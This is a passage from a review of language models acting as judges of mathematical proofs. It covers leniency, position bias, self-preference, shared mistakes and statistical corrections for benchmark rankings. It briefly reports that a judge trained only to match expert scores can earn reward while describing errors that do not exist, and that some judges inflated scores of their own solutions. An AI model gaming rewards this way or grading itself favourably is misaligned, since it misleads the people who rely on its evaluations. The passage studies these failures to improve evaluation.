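When Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify with a vote over eight runs, its acceptance of correct solutions rose from 78.6% to 92.1%, apparently because its mistaken rejections varied from run to run. Its success rate on flawed solutions barely changed, from 18.0% to 18.8%. The voting method probably contributed to this, because each run voted for the step where it found the first error. Runs that rejected a solution at different steps split their votes, while all the runs that accepted it cast the same vote.

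Repeating a prompt may not make the final verdict stable. Naik and colleagues ran their best single prompt 12 times and passed a proof if enough runs accepted it. Self-consistency remained low because, on uncertain proofs, the number of accepting runs was close to the threshold, above it in some trials and below it in others.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a flawed proof without finding its fatal error. The proof about the circle also makes a minor slip in step 5, mixing up two sign conventions. A judge that rejected the proof only for that slip would get the same score on it as a judge that found the fatal error. But a judge that rejects proofs over sign conventions will also reject some correct ones, so its apparent accuracy may not carry over to another set of proofs.

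When Kong and colleagues scored the judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts, the average score on flawed proofs fell from 57.5% to 45.2%. GPT-OSS-120B graded the reasons by comparing each judge's explanation with the experts' notes, and it agreed with human assessors on this task 96.7% of the time.

The 12.3 points measure lost credit, so the number of badly explained verdicts could be higher or lower. A rejection earned full credit if it identified all the relevant errors, three quarters if it found the fatal error but missed minor ones or added a few false complaints, and half if it missed the fatal error. If all the lost credit came from missed fatal errors, judges rejected about 25 of every 100 flawed proofs without finding the fatal error. If it all came from missed minor errors or false complaints, that figure would be zero.

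Other evidence suggests the true figure is well above zero. When Naik and colleagues used a set of prompts designed to expose errors, about 15% of the errors that GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-35B reported didn't match the known error in the proof. Some of these mismatches may be GPT-5 mini's mistakes, because it wrote the descriptions of the known errors and people checked only a sample of them.

When reasons counted, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score, 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 64.9. The score is a balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a judge's results on correct proofs and on flawed ones, which were 78.1% and 55.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a judge can't get a high score by passing nearly everything. The experts distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones, but a proof with only a recoverable error still counts as flawed,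 so a judge that sensibly overlooks a slip in notation loses credit.

Training can produce judges that score proofs correctly for the wrong reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a 2025 report on a model that checks its own proofs, explains that if training rewards a judge only for predicting the experts' score, the judge can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by matching that score, even if the errors it describes aren't there.

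### Proving theorems and judging proofs

Kong and colleagues found little overall relationship between models' ability to prove doctoral-level problems and their ability to judge proofs. GPT-5.5 was the best prover, with a success rate of 62%, but its balanced F1 as a judge was only 58. GLM-5.2, the best judge with a balanced F1 of 68, proved 36% of the theorems.

As a judge, GPT-5.5 also overlooks kinds of error that it seldom makes as a prover. Faulty reasoning and structural problems, such as missing cases, account for 28 of its 94 failures as a prover but 99 of the 112 flawed proofs that it passed as a judge. The comparison is imperfect because weaker models, which make more of these errors, wrote many of the proofs it judged. Still, avoiding a mistake and noticing it in someone else's proof appear to be different skills.

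The difference is larger in formal mathematics. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 250 pairs of proofs written for the proof assistant Lean. Each pair contained one correct proof and one incorrect proof, and the judge had to choose the correct one. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times.

| Judge | Right with correct proof first | Right with correct proof second | Right in both orders |
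|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 58.6% | 39.7% |
| LMUnit-72B | 66.4% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 33.2% | 58.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model built to write Lean proofs, nearly always chose whichever proof came first. If the correct proof had always come first, it would have looked like the best judge in the table, but averaged over both orders it was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Most of the other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, also favoured the first proof, though much less strongly, while RISE-Judge-7B favoured the second.

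Ulusan and colleagues suggest that specialised provers judge badly because they are trained to produce correct proofs and get little practice at finding errors. Models trained to compare answers did better overall, but often by relying on superficial differences. CompassJudger-14B chose the correct answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown on every pair where the wrong answer was written in Python instead of Lean, but on only 2% of pairs where the wrong answer was a long, elaborate Lean proof.

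Position bias matters when a judge picks the best of several attempts, and running each comparison in both orders will expose it. It can't affect a judge that grades one proof at a time, as most benchmark judges do.

### Failures that frontier judges share

Frontier judges also accept plausible but invalid arguments, especially without a reference solution to compare them with. Ma and colleagues describe a proof by o3 of a Putnam problem that relied on an inequality that is false for some of the numbers involved. With a reference solution and marking scheme, their judge found the false inequality and gave the proof 1 point out of 7, but without them it judged the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. On the weakest proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, the judge's scores without these aids were 1.7 points too high on average.

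*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 passed an invalid proof and rejected several valid ones, often because it objected to standard notation. The same mistakes recurred in every trial. Checking the proof one sentence at a time didn't prevent them. The test included only 11 valid proofs, too few to estimate error rates.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of judges on university-level proofs, attributes such failures to difficulty following how each step depends on earlier ones. Its judges tended not to give a zero to any answer that contained coherent mathematics, even if the mathematics was irrelevant to the problem. They also rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems. In those cases they can't simply have been filling gaps in the proof of a true result, because no valid argument existed.

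Small judges mainly differ in how often they make these mistakes and how much their verdicts vary between runs. Some also have trouble using a reference solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, a reference solution and marking scheme improved most judges' agreement with experts, but GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with them. The smaller models often failed to follow the reference and made up details in their assessments.

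A reference solution can also make a small judge much more generous. In another of the study's tests, adding a reference solution and marking scheme moved the average score from Qwen3.5-9B, without its reasoning mode, from 0.6 points too high to 3.2 points too high. The average from Qwen3.5-27B went from 3.4 points too low to 1.5 points too high. The flawed proofs in this test were versions of the reference solution with errors inserted, and often followed its wording closely. The judges may have treated that resemblance as evidence that a proof was correct.

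## Why a judge favours some models' proofs over others'

A judge shows favouritism only when its error rates differ between generators. A judge that is equally lenient on every generator's flawed proofs raises all their scores, but it raises a weak generator's score the most, because a weak generator writes more flawed proofs. This can look like favouritism in a table of scores.

Leniency alone can have a large effect. On the graph theory problems in *QEDBENCH*, experts passed 89.5% of the proofs by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and 15.8% of those by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most lenient judge in the study, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8% of flawed proofs across all subjects. If it had applied exactly that rate to both generators and passed all their correct proofs, their pass rates would have been:

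- Gemini 3.0 Pro: 89.5 + 0.748 × 10.5 = 97.4%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 15.8 + 0.748 × 84.2 = 78.8%

Gemini's lead would have fallen from 74 points to 19, even though the judge treated both generators alike. Something similar happened in graph theory, where Llama's pass rate, averaged over five generators, was 37 points above the experts'. Gemini's pass rate could rise by at most 10.5 points there, so the other four generators' rates must have risen by nearly 44 points on average.

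A judge that favours some generators' proofs can systematically rank a worse generator above a better one. Uniform leniency doesn't do this, so long as the judge passes correct proofs more often than flawed ones, but it narrows the gaps between generators' scores, which makes the ranking more sensitive to chance.

Much of the published evidence on favouritism gives only the judge's accuracy on each generator's proofs, or the difference between the judge's pass rate and the experts', without separate acceptance rates for flawed and correct proofs. Both measures can vary between generators even when the judge is impartial.

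### Seven judges on university-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* tests the largest set of judges and generators against each other on university mathematics. Its 272 problems cover ten subjects, from differential equations to combinatorics. Five models tried each problem: Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Pro, o3-deep-research and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.9. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

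Seven judges then graded the same proofs using a marking scheme for each problem. The table compares their grading with the experts'. The last three columns give each judge's pass rate minus the experts', in percentage points.

| Judge | Average score minus experts' | Combinatorics | Graph theory | Complex analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.106 | +47 | +37 | +12 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.083 | +26 | +29 | −4 |
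| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.061 | +5 | +14 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.060 | +2 | +11 | −17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.040 | +5 | +7 | −46 |
| Grok 4 | +0.037 | +5 | +5 | −33 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | +0.035 | −2 | +1 | −29 |

All seven judges were too generous on average. The study's headline figures are higher than those in the first column because they come from the subject in which each judge was most generous. There, the average score given by Llama 4 Maverick was too high by 0.36, by Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30, by DeepSeek-V3 0.20 and by Claude Opus 4.5 0.18.

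A judge can pass about the same share of proofs as the experts and still make many errors. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, which was closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge's rate. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the correct ones, and the two kinds of error largely cancelled out. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which agreed best with the experts across subjects, passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs.

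Two features of the experiment may have affected these results. Each judge had to give its score before explaining it. Llama 4 Maverick doesn't reason before it answers, so it had to score long proofs without working through them, which may explain some of its leniency. GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the judges, also drafted the marking schemes. Experts revised the drafts, but the schemes may still have been easier for GPT-5.2 Pro to apply than for the other judges.

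The gaps between generators were smaller in the judges' combined scores than in the experts' scores, as would happen if the judges were uniformly lenient. Experts gave Gemini 3.0 Pro an average of 0.91, and the judges gave it 0.957, a gain of 0.047. The other four generators gained an average of about 0.064, calculated from the overall averages. Gemini's lead over their average therefore shrank from 0.144 to 0.127. The effect is mild, but averaging over seven judges can hide larger biases in individual judges.

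### Judges grading their own proofs

The simplest kind of favouritism to look for is self-preference. Earlier research had found that language models often favour their own writing, and Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether they also favour their own proofs. Four of the judges had written some of the proofs in the test set. The table gives each judge's accuracy on each generator's proofs, with its accuracy on its own proofs in bold.

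| Generator | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: o4-mini | Judge: o3 | Judge: Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **79.4%** | 86.9% | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.1% | **81.3%** | 84.8% | 81.9% |
| o3 | 91.6% | 83.1% | **76.9%** | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.6% | 84.1% | 87.8% | **84.4%** |

Three of the four judges were least accurate on their own proofs. The difference was largest for o3, which averaged 86.2% on the other models' proofs and 76.9% on its own. Qwen3-235B, the cheapest of the four, was most accurate on its own proofs. For each generator's proofs, the other three judges' accuracy averaged between 84% and 85%, so differences in grading difficulty don't explain the pattern.

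Chance could explain some of this. Six generators wrote the 292 test proofs, about 50 each, so each figure in the table has a margin of error of around ten points. If judges graded their own proofs as well as they graded other models' proofs, each would have a one-in-four chance of doing worst on its own proofs, and at least three of the four judges would do so about 5% of the time. The pattern is probably real, but the sizes of the differences are very uncertain.

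A judge's lower accuracy on its own proofs also doesn't show whether it was too generous to itself. If 36% of o3's proofs were correct, the average for the test set, o3 misjudged about 23 of every 100 of its own proofs. It would have given itself 59% if all 23 were flawed proofs that it passed, or 13% if all 23 were correct proofs that it rejected. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes, but the accuracy figures are equally consistent with models rejecting their own correct proofs.

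Models can still judge their own proofs well enough for the verdicts to be useful. In another of the study's experiments, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then chose one. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. The model's choice was correct 36% of the time when it graded the proofs one by one and picked from those with the highest grades, and 47% of the time when it compared them in pairs. Both methods did better than random choice, so o4-mini must have detected some of its own errors.

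The 2026 USAMO provides more direct evidence of generosity, although it comes from a secondary source. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* reports that the benchmark project MathArena had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade every solution. Gemini and Opus both inflated the scores of their own solutions, while GPT-5.4 had little bias towards itself and was the most reliable judge. The competition has only six problems, so a few unusual solutions could strongly affect this comparison.

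MathArena's grading rule limited the effect of the bias. If the three judges' scores were within two points of each other, the solution received the lowest. Otherwise, a person decided. For example, if Gemini gave its own solution 7 points and the other judges gave it 5, the solution got 5. A judge couldn't raise its own solution's score above the other judges' scores unless a person stepped in, though it could lower a rival's by up to two points. When people checked the results, they changed the scores of only three solutions, none by more than two points.

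There is less evidence on small judges. Grayzel checked whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the older DeepSeek-R1, one of the three generators in ProofBench. Out of 145 proofs from each generator, the judge passed 4 fewer than the experts did for DeepSeek-R1, 7 fewer for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 fewer for o3. The gap was smallest for DeepSeek-R1, but Grayzel notes that the sample is too small to establish a difference.

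An impartial judge could also have produced these numbers. Over the whole collection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 61% of the correct proofs and about 5% of the flawed ones. A judge this strict lowers the pass count more for generators that write more correct proofs. Applying the same two rates to every generator would produce the shortfalls of 4, 7 and 10 if the generators had written about 25, 31 and 38 correct proofs, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore appear favoured only because it wrote fewer correct proofs. The results are best read as showing no clear favouritism, though they can't rule out a small amount.

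These studies suggest that some frontier judges favour their own proofs, but the evidence comes mainly from one competition with six problems. The studies give no good evidence that small judges do the same.

### Familiar style

A judge might favour its own proofs because their style is familiar, even if it doesn't identify them as its own. A familiar layout or turn of phrase might make the judge less likely to question a proof.

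To test whether style makes a judge favour its own proofs, researchers could rewrite a set of proofs in a neutral style without changing the mathematics, then have the judge grade both versions. If the judge favours its own proofs only in the original version, style is the cause. If it still favours them after the rewrite, it must be responding to something in the argument.

MathArena reformatted the USAMO solutions to remove stylistic differences before its three models graded them, but Intelligibberish reports that two of the judges still inflated the scores of their own solutions. Surface style therefore does not seem to be the whole cause. However, reformatting can leave other differences between models' proofs, such as the order of the steps or the choice of lemmas. It may also have reduced a larger bias, but measuring that reduction would require grades for the original solutions.

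Models from the same developer often write alike, so a judge that rewards familiar style should overrate proofs from related models. Grayzel tested this by comparing DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts on proofs from DeepSeek-R1 and two unrelated models, but the test was too small to settle the question.

### Shared mistakes

A model that treats a false lemma as true may use it in a proof and then accept it when judging that proof. It would then be too lenient on its own proofs even if every proof were written in the same neutral style. This would also be consistent with the low accuracy of three of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges on their own proofs, if those judges erred mostly by accepting flawed proofs.

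Researchers could test this directly by having each judge solve the problem before grading, then checking whether it passes a flawed proof more often when its own attempt contains the same flaw. None of the studies discussed here ran this test, and their indirect evidence is mixed.

Judges from many developers overlook some of the same errors. One problem in *QEDBENCH* concerned the numbers of the form a + b√5, with a and b rational. As part of its proof, o3-deep-research had to show that a map φ which preserves addition and multiplication leaves every rational number q unchanged. It argued that φ(q) = qφ(1) = q. But preserving multiplication gives only φ(q) = φ(q)φ(1), and replacing φ(q) with q on the right assumes the result. An expert gave the proof 0.5, partly for this circular step. All seven judges, each from a different company, overlooked it, and several gave the proof full marks.

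This example is less serious than it sounds, because the claim is a standard fact that many readers would accept without proof. The experts were also fairly lenient about the missing justification, giving 0.75 to proofs by GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro that omitted it.

Generators can share mistakes too. Another problem asked for the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which is a second graph with a vertex for each region of the first. The required construction works only if the original graph is connected. All five generators missed this condition, and the expert gave each proof 0.5.

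Shared mistakes lead a judge to favour some models' proofs only if it has more mistakes in common with those models than with others. If every model fails to notice the same kind of error, the judge is too lenient with all of them. Gemini and Opus reportedly gave their own USAMO solutions inflated scores, which could be due to shared mistakes or to traces of familiar style that survived the reformatting.

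Judges also miss mistakes that they seldom make themselves, as GPT-5.5 did in Kong and colleagues' study. Shared mistakes therefore probably explain only some of what judges miss.

### Polish and length

A confident, well-organised proof can look more rigorous than it is. If judges reward confident, well-organised writing, they will favour models that write this way, whoever built them. Length might have a similar effect, because a long proof with many routine details gives a judge more correct material to approve.

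In an example from *QEDBENCH*, o3-deep-research based its proof for an algorithms problem on a false bound for the number of connected sets in a graph. An expert gave the proof 0.25 because the bound was its main step. Claude Opus 4.5, as judge, overlooked the error and gave the proof 0.75, praising the way it set up the problem and treating its incompleteness as the main fault.

A single case can't show that polish caused Opus to miss the false bound, since Opus might have missed it in a badly written proof too. A better test would compare the scores judges give to terse and elaborate versions of the same argument. Failing that, researchers could check whether, among proofs that experts graded equally, judges score the longer or tidier ones higher.

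In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) predicted about 70% of judges' decisions on mathematical tasks from linguistic cues. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the judges relied on those cues. Stronger models tend to write differently from weaker ones, so wording would partly predict even the decisions of a judge that considered only the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues' simple classifier, which reached 75% accuracy on proofs without following the arguments, worked for much the same reason.

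Length can also lower a generator's score. The generators in *QEDBENCH* had an output limit, and some proofs broke off before the end. Judges readily noticed this and deducted marks, even when they missed a more serious mathematical error. Wordy generators were more likely to reach the limit, so on this benchmark extra length may have lost them more marks than it gained.

Human graders notice style too. One expert described a proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as "quite childish writing" and objected to its capital letters and the box around its conclusion. The style probably didn't affect the grade, because the proof received 0.75, the same as the proofs by GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro that left the same step unjustified. If style does affect other grades, a judge that ignores it will seem, compared with human graders, to favour models that write badly.

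### Strong generators make subtler mistakes

A judge may also favour a generator because the generator's mistakes are hard to find. Weak models sometimes leave obvious signs of their errors. In one analysis problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached a contradiction in its own example, wrote "Wait, this suggests a miscalculation" mid-proof, and replaced the example with another that also failed. Most judges should be able to catch that. Many other flawed proofs in *QEDBENCH* were sound except for one or two subtle gaps, such as confusing two kinds of convergence.

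The pass mark adds to the effect. In the experts' scheme, a proof with a small unexplained step gets 0.9 and passes, while a proof with a small logical error gets 0.75 and fails. A judge will wrongly pass the second proof if it just mistakes the error for an omission, but it would have to misjudge almost the whole argument to pass a proof worth 0.25. So a generator whose failures are mostly near misses will have more of them accepted. Grayzel's small judges showed this tendency when they all passed the same flawed proofs, most of which human graders had scored just below the pass mark.

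If judges favour some models' proofs because those models are stronger provers, unrelated judges should all pass more of the strong models' flawed proofs. Published accuracy figures allow only a rough check of this. In Dekoninck and colleagues' table, the judges that hadn't written the proofs were equally accurate on proofs from all four generators, even though Qwen3-235B was a much weaker prover than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests the effect of generator strength was small.

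However, a judge can be equally accurate on two generators and still favour one slightly. Suppose it is 84.4% accurate on both and passes 90% of the correct proofs from each. If half of the first generator's proofs are correct and a quarter of the second's are, the judge must be passing about 21% of the first's flawed proofs and about 17% of the second's. It is slightly more lenient with the better generator, which the accuracy figures don't show.

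This kind of favouritism would be difficult to remove. The errors really are harder to see, so reformatting the proofs or excluding judges from the generator's own family wouldn't help. Human graders probably miss more of them too. This favouritism also works in the opposite direction from leniency, because it raises the scores of strong generators, so the two could partly cancel out in a benchmark's results.

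### Subjects and faulty problems

If a judge is stricter in some subjects than in others, and generators are strong in different subjects, the judge can favour one generator without responding to anything distinctive about its proofs.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate in complex analysis, for example, was 46 points below the experts', so it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct proofs in that subject, compared with 12.3% across all subjects. *QEDBENCH* attributes such harshness to judges penalising proofs for omitting steps that experts accept as common knowledge. A generator whose best proofs were mostly in complex analysis would lose far more marks from this judge than one that was strongest in other subjects.

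Generators differ in which subjects they get wrong. Experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations but only 27.3% of its proofs in combinatorics. If a judge passes flawed proofs more often in combinatorics than in other subjects, Claude will benefit more than a generator whose errors are in other subjects. To distinguish this from a bias towards Claude, researchers have to compare generators within each subject. With five generators and ten subjects, even 1,300 proofs leave only about 27 for each combination, and only some of those are flawed.

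The choice of marking scheme can also affect generators unequally. *QEDBENCH* had its judges grade the proofs a second time with a stricter scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. Gemini 3.0 Pro's average fell by 0.031 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.017, which narrowed Gemini's lead from 0.074 to 0.060. Gemini may have relied on advanced theorems more often. A benchmark maker might reasonably choose either scheme, but the stricter one favours Claude relative to Gemini.

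When a problem asks for a proof of a false statement, judges tend to favour generators that claim to prove it over those that point out the mistake. In one algebra problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "proved" such a statement using a false claim about polynomials in two variables. An expert gave the proof 0, while nearly all the judges gave 0.9 to proofs of this kind. In a problem about minimum spanning trees, DeepSeek-V3, as judge, took a quarter of the marks off an answer because the answer refuted the false part of the statement instead of proving it. Benchmark makers can avoid this bias by checking the problems first.

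Experts can also be inconsistent when grading answers to faulty problems. One such problem called for a symmetrical Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons, which is impossible for six or more sets. The expert assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's answers both begin with "The solution is wrong", but Claude's answer got 0.75 and DeepSeek's got 0. A judge that gave both answers 0 would appear to be biased against Claude.

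## How judge errors change a benchmark ranking

When a language model grades the proofs, three numbers determine a generator's expected score. They are the true share of its proofs that are correct (p), the judge's correct-proof acceptance rate on those proofs (a) and the judge's flawed-proof acceptance rate (b). Correct proofs that pass make up pa of the total, and flawed proofs that pass make up (1 − p)b. The observed pass rate q is therefore

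q = pa + (1 − p)b

A perfect judge accepts every correct proof (a = 1) and no incorrect ones (b = 0), so the measured score q equals the true share of correct proofs p. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.20, a generator that gets half its proofs right scores 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.55.

### Uniform errors shrink every gap

The formula can also be written as q = b + p(a − b). If a and b are the same for every generator, the judge's errors multiply every gap between generators by a − b. For example, if 50% of Model A's proofs and 45% of Model B's are correct, a judge with a = 0.90 and b = 0.20 for both models gives them scores of 55% and 51.5%, so a lead of 5 points becomes 3.5. The order can't reverse as long as the judge passes correct proofs more often than flawed ones (a > b).

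The factor a − b is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. In Naik and colleagues' comparison, the worst judge had a balanced accuracy of 76.6% and the best had 87.7%, which give factors of 0.53 and 0.75. A 5-point lead would shrink to 2.7 points with the worst judge and to 3.8 points with the best.

Uniform errors also raise low scores and lower high ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the errors cancel out when a generator's true score p equals b / (b + 1 − a), where a and b are the shares of correct and flawed proofs that the judge passes. A judge that passes 90% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones therefore overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above it.

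Chance can more easily reverse a smaller gap. Suppose Models A and B each submit 800 proofs, four for each of 200 problems, and treat the proofs as independent. With perfect grading, B would finish ahead of A by luck about 2% of the time. With the judge above, that rises to about 8%. A benchmark maker can compensate by collecting more proofs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,560 proofs from each model with perfect grading and about 3,190 with this judge.

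### How a worse model can come out ahead

Grading more proofs doesn't correct for a judge that accepts flawed proofs from one model more readily than from the other. For example, a judge might accept the same share of both models' correct proofs but accept 15% of Model A's flawed proofs and 30% of Model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of correct proofs | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Correct-proof acceptance rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
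| Flawed-proof acceptance rate | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Score from correct proofs | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Score from flawed proofs | 0.075 | 0.165 |
| Observed pass rate | 0.525 | 0.570 |

Model B leads by 4.5 points, although fewer of its proofs are correct. A larger benchmark would only make this incorrect ranking look more certain.

A much smaller difference would be enough. When a is the same for both models, B overtakes A once B's flawed-proof acceptance rate exceeds A's by more than

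(a − b) × (true gap) / (1 − B's true rate)

where b is the rate for Model A. Here this is 0.75 × 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.07. The judge would reverse the ranking by passing 22% of B's flawed proofs and 15% of A's.

The threshold depends strongly on how hard the benchmark is. If the true rates were 10% for A and 5% for B, a difference of 4 points between the flawed-proof acceptance rates would reverse the order. If they were 90% and 85%, the difference would have to be 25 points, because the judge would have few flawed proofs to accept. On such an easy benchmark, errors on correct proofs matter more. Rejecting about 4 points more of A's correct proofs than of B's would put B ahead.

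Favouritism doesn't always threaten the ranking. If it benefits the stronger model, it protects the right order and can even exaggerate the gap.

### Correcting the scores

If a and b are known, solving the pass-rate formula for p removes the bias:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. The estimates of a and b come from a calibration set, a sample of the proofs graded by both humans and the judge. In the example, the correction gives (0.525 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.50 for Model A and (0.570 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.45 for Model B, which restores the true order.

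This works because each model has its own value of b. It would be cheaper to estimate a single value from both models' proofs and use it for both. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of flawed proofs from the two models, the pooled value is 0.225. The corrected scores are then

- Model A: (0.525 − 0.225) / 0.675 = 0.444
- Model B: (0.570 − 0.225) / 0.675 = 0.511

Model B is still ahead, and its false lead has grown from 4.5 points to 6.7. A pooled correction subtracts one constant from every score and divides every result by another, so it can never change the order. It also magnifies any favouritism in the scores.

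In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this problem by simulating two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. The judge's a − b was 0.3 for the first model. As its a − b for the second model rose, the pooled correction became more biased. When the second value reached 0.6, the pooled correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often.

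Fiedler also looked for such differences in real data, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives a − b for each combination of judge and model.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
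| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In the worked example, a − b was 0.75 for Model A and 0.60 for Model B, a difference of 0.15. The differences in biology are about twice as large, and a pooled correction there put the less accurate model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The unrelated Mistral judge was also less accurate on Gemma 3's answers, so self-preference doesn't explain the pattern.

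The raw scores could be misleading even in mathematics, where the judges did better. The two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's verdicts put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

These were exam answers, and the judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in biology than Naik and colleagues' judges were on olympiad proofs. Proof judges' accuracy may therefore vary less between the models they grade. Fiedler's advice to estimate a − b separately for each model before sharing a correction between them still applies. A confidence interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. Mistral Large's interval in mathematics, for example, includes zero but also differences larger than the one that reversed the ranking in the worked example.

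### How many human grades this takes

To check whether a judge favours Model B, researchers need human-graded flawed proofs from both models. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 30% at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

ProofBench has about 341 flawed proofs from three generators, an average of about 114 per generator, which is slightly too few. The Open Proof Corpus test set has about 31 per generator, which is far too few.

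Detecting a difference between 15% and 22%, which is enough to reverse the ranking in the example, takes about 480 flawed proofs per model. The full Open Proof Corpus has about that many on average for each of its six generators, but those models date from 2025, and grading as many proofs from newer models would again take weeks. A study with a smaller sample can easily find "no significant favouritism" even when the judge favours a model enough to change the ranking.

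Correcting the scores precisely is also expensive. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + p² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)²

Here n is the number of proofs that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of flawed and correct proofs in the calibration set. The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate and shrinks as the judge grades more proofs. The other two are the uncertainty in the judge's error rates and shrink only with more human grading. Dividing by (a − b)² makes all three terms larger, so a poor judge needs many more human grades than a good one.

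The Rogan–Gladen correction ignores the share of proofs in the human-graded calibration set that are correct. An alternative, PPI++, starts from that share and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's pass rate on the whole benchmark and its pass rate on the calibration set. The size of the adjustment also depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones.

The table compares the methods when humans grade 236 randomly chosen proofs from each model in the worked example. About 118 of Model A's proofs and 130 of Model B's are flawed. The table's figures assume that the judge grades enough other proofs to make the first term of the formula negligible.

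| Method | Standard error, Model A | Standard error, Model B | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 3.3 points | 3.2 points | 14% |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate for each model | 2.9 points | 4.3 points | 17% |
| PPI++, separate for each model | 2.1 points | 2.6 points | 7% |

For Model B, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the same human grades alone, so a benchmark maker would do better to ignore the judge than to use this method. PPI++ benefits somewhat from the judge, but even with 472 human grades it would rank the models in the wrong order 7% of the time. PPI++ was also more dependable than Rogan–Gladen in Fiedler's simulations, where its confidence intervals stayed close to their stated coverage as the judge got worse.

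Rogan–Gladen remains valid when the calibration set and the benchmark have different shares of correct proofs, provided that a and b are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that competing methods can become biased in this case. A benchmark maker could therefore calibrate a judge on IMO-GradingBench, despite its artificial mix of good and bad solutions, and use that calibration on another benchmark. But a and b would have to stay the same for new problems and new generators, and they would change for a generator that makes subtler mistakes.

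Lee and colleagues also reduce the amount of human grading needed by choosing how many proofs of each kind to include. They start with a pilot of about ten correct and ten flawed proofs, then add more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For Model B, the variance formula gives a ratio of nearly two flawed proofs to each correct one. On a new benchmark, this saves less grading than it seems to, because nobody knows which proofs are flawed until a human has graded them.

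### Changing the judge

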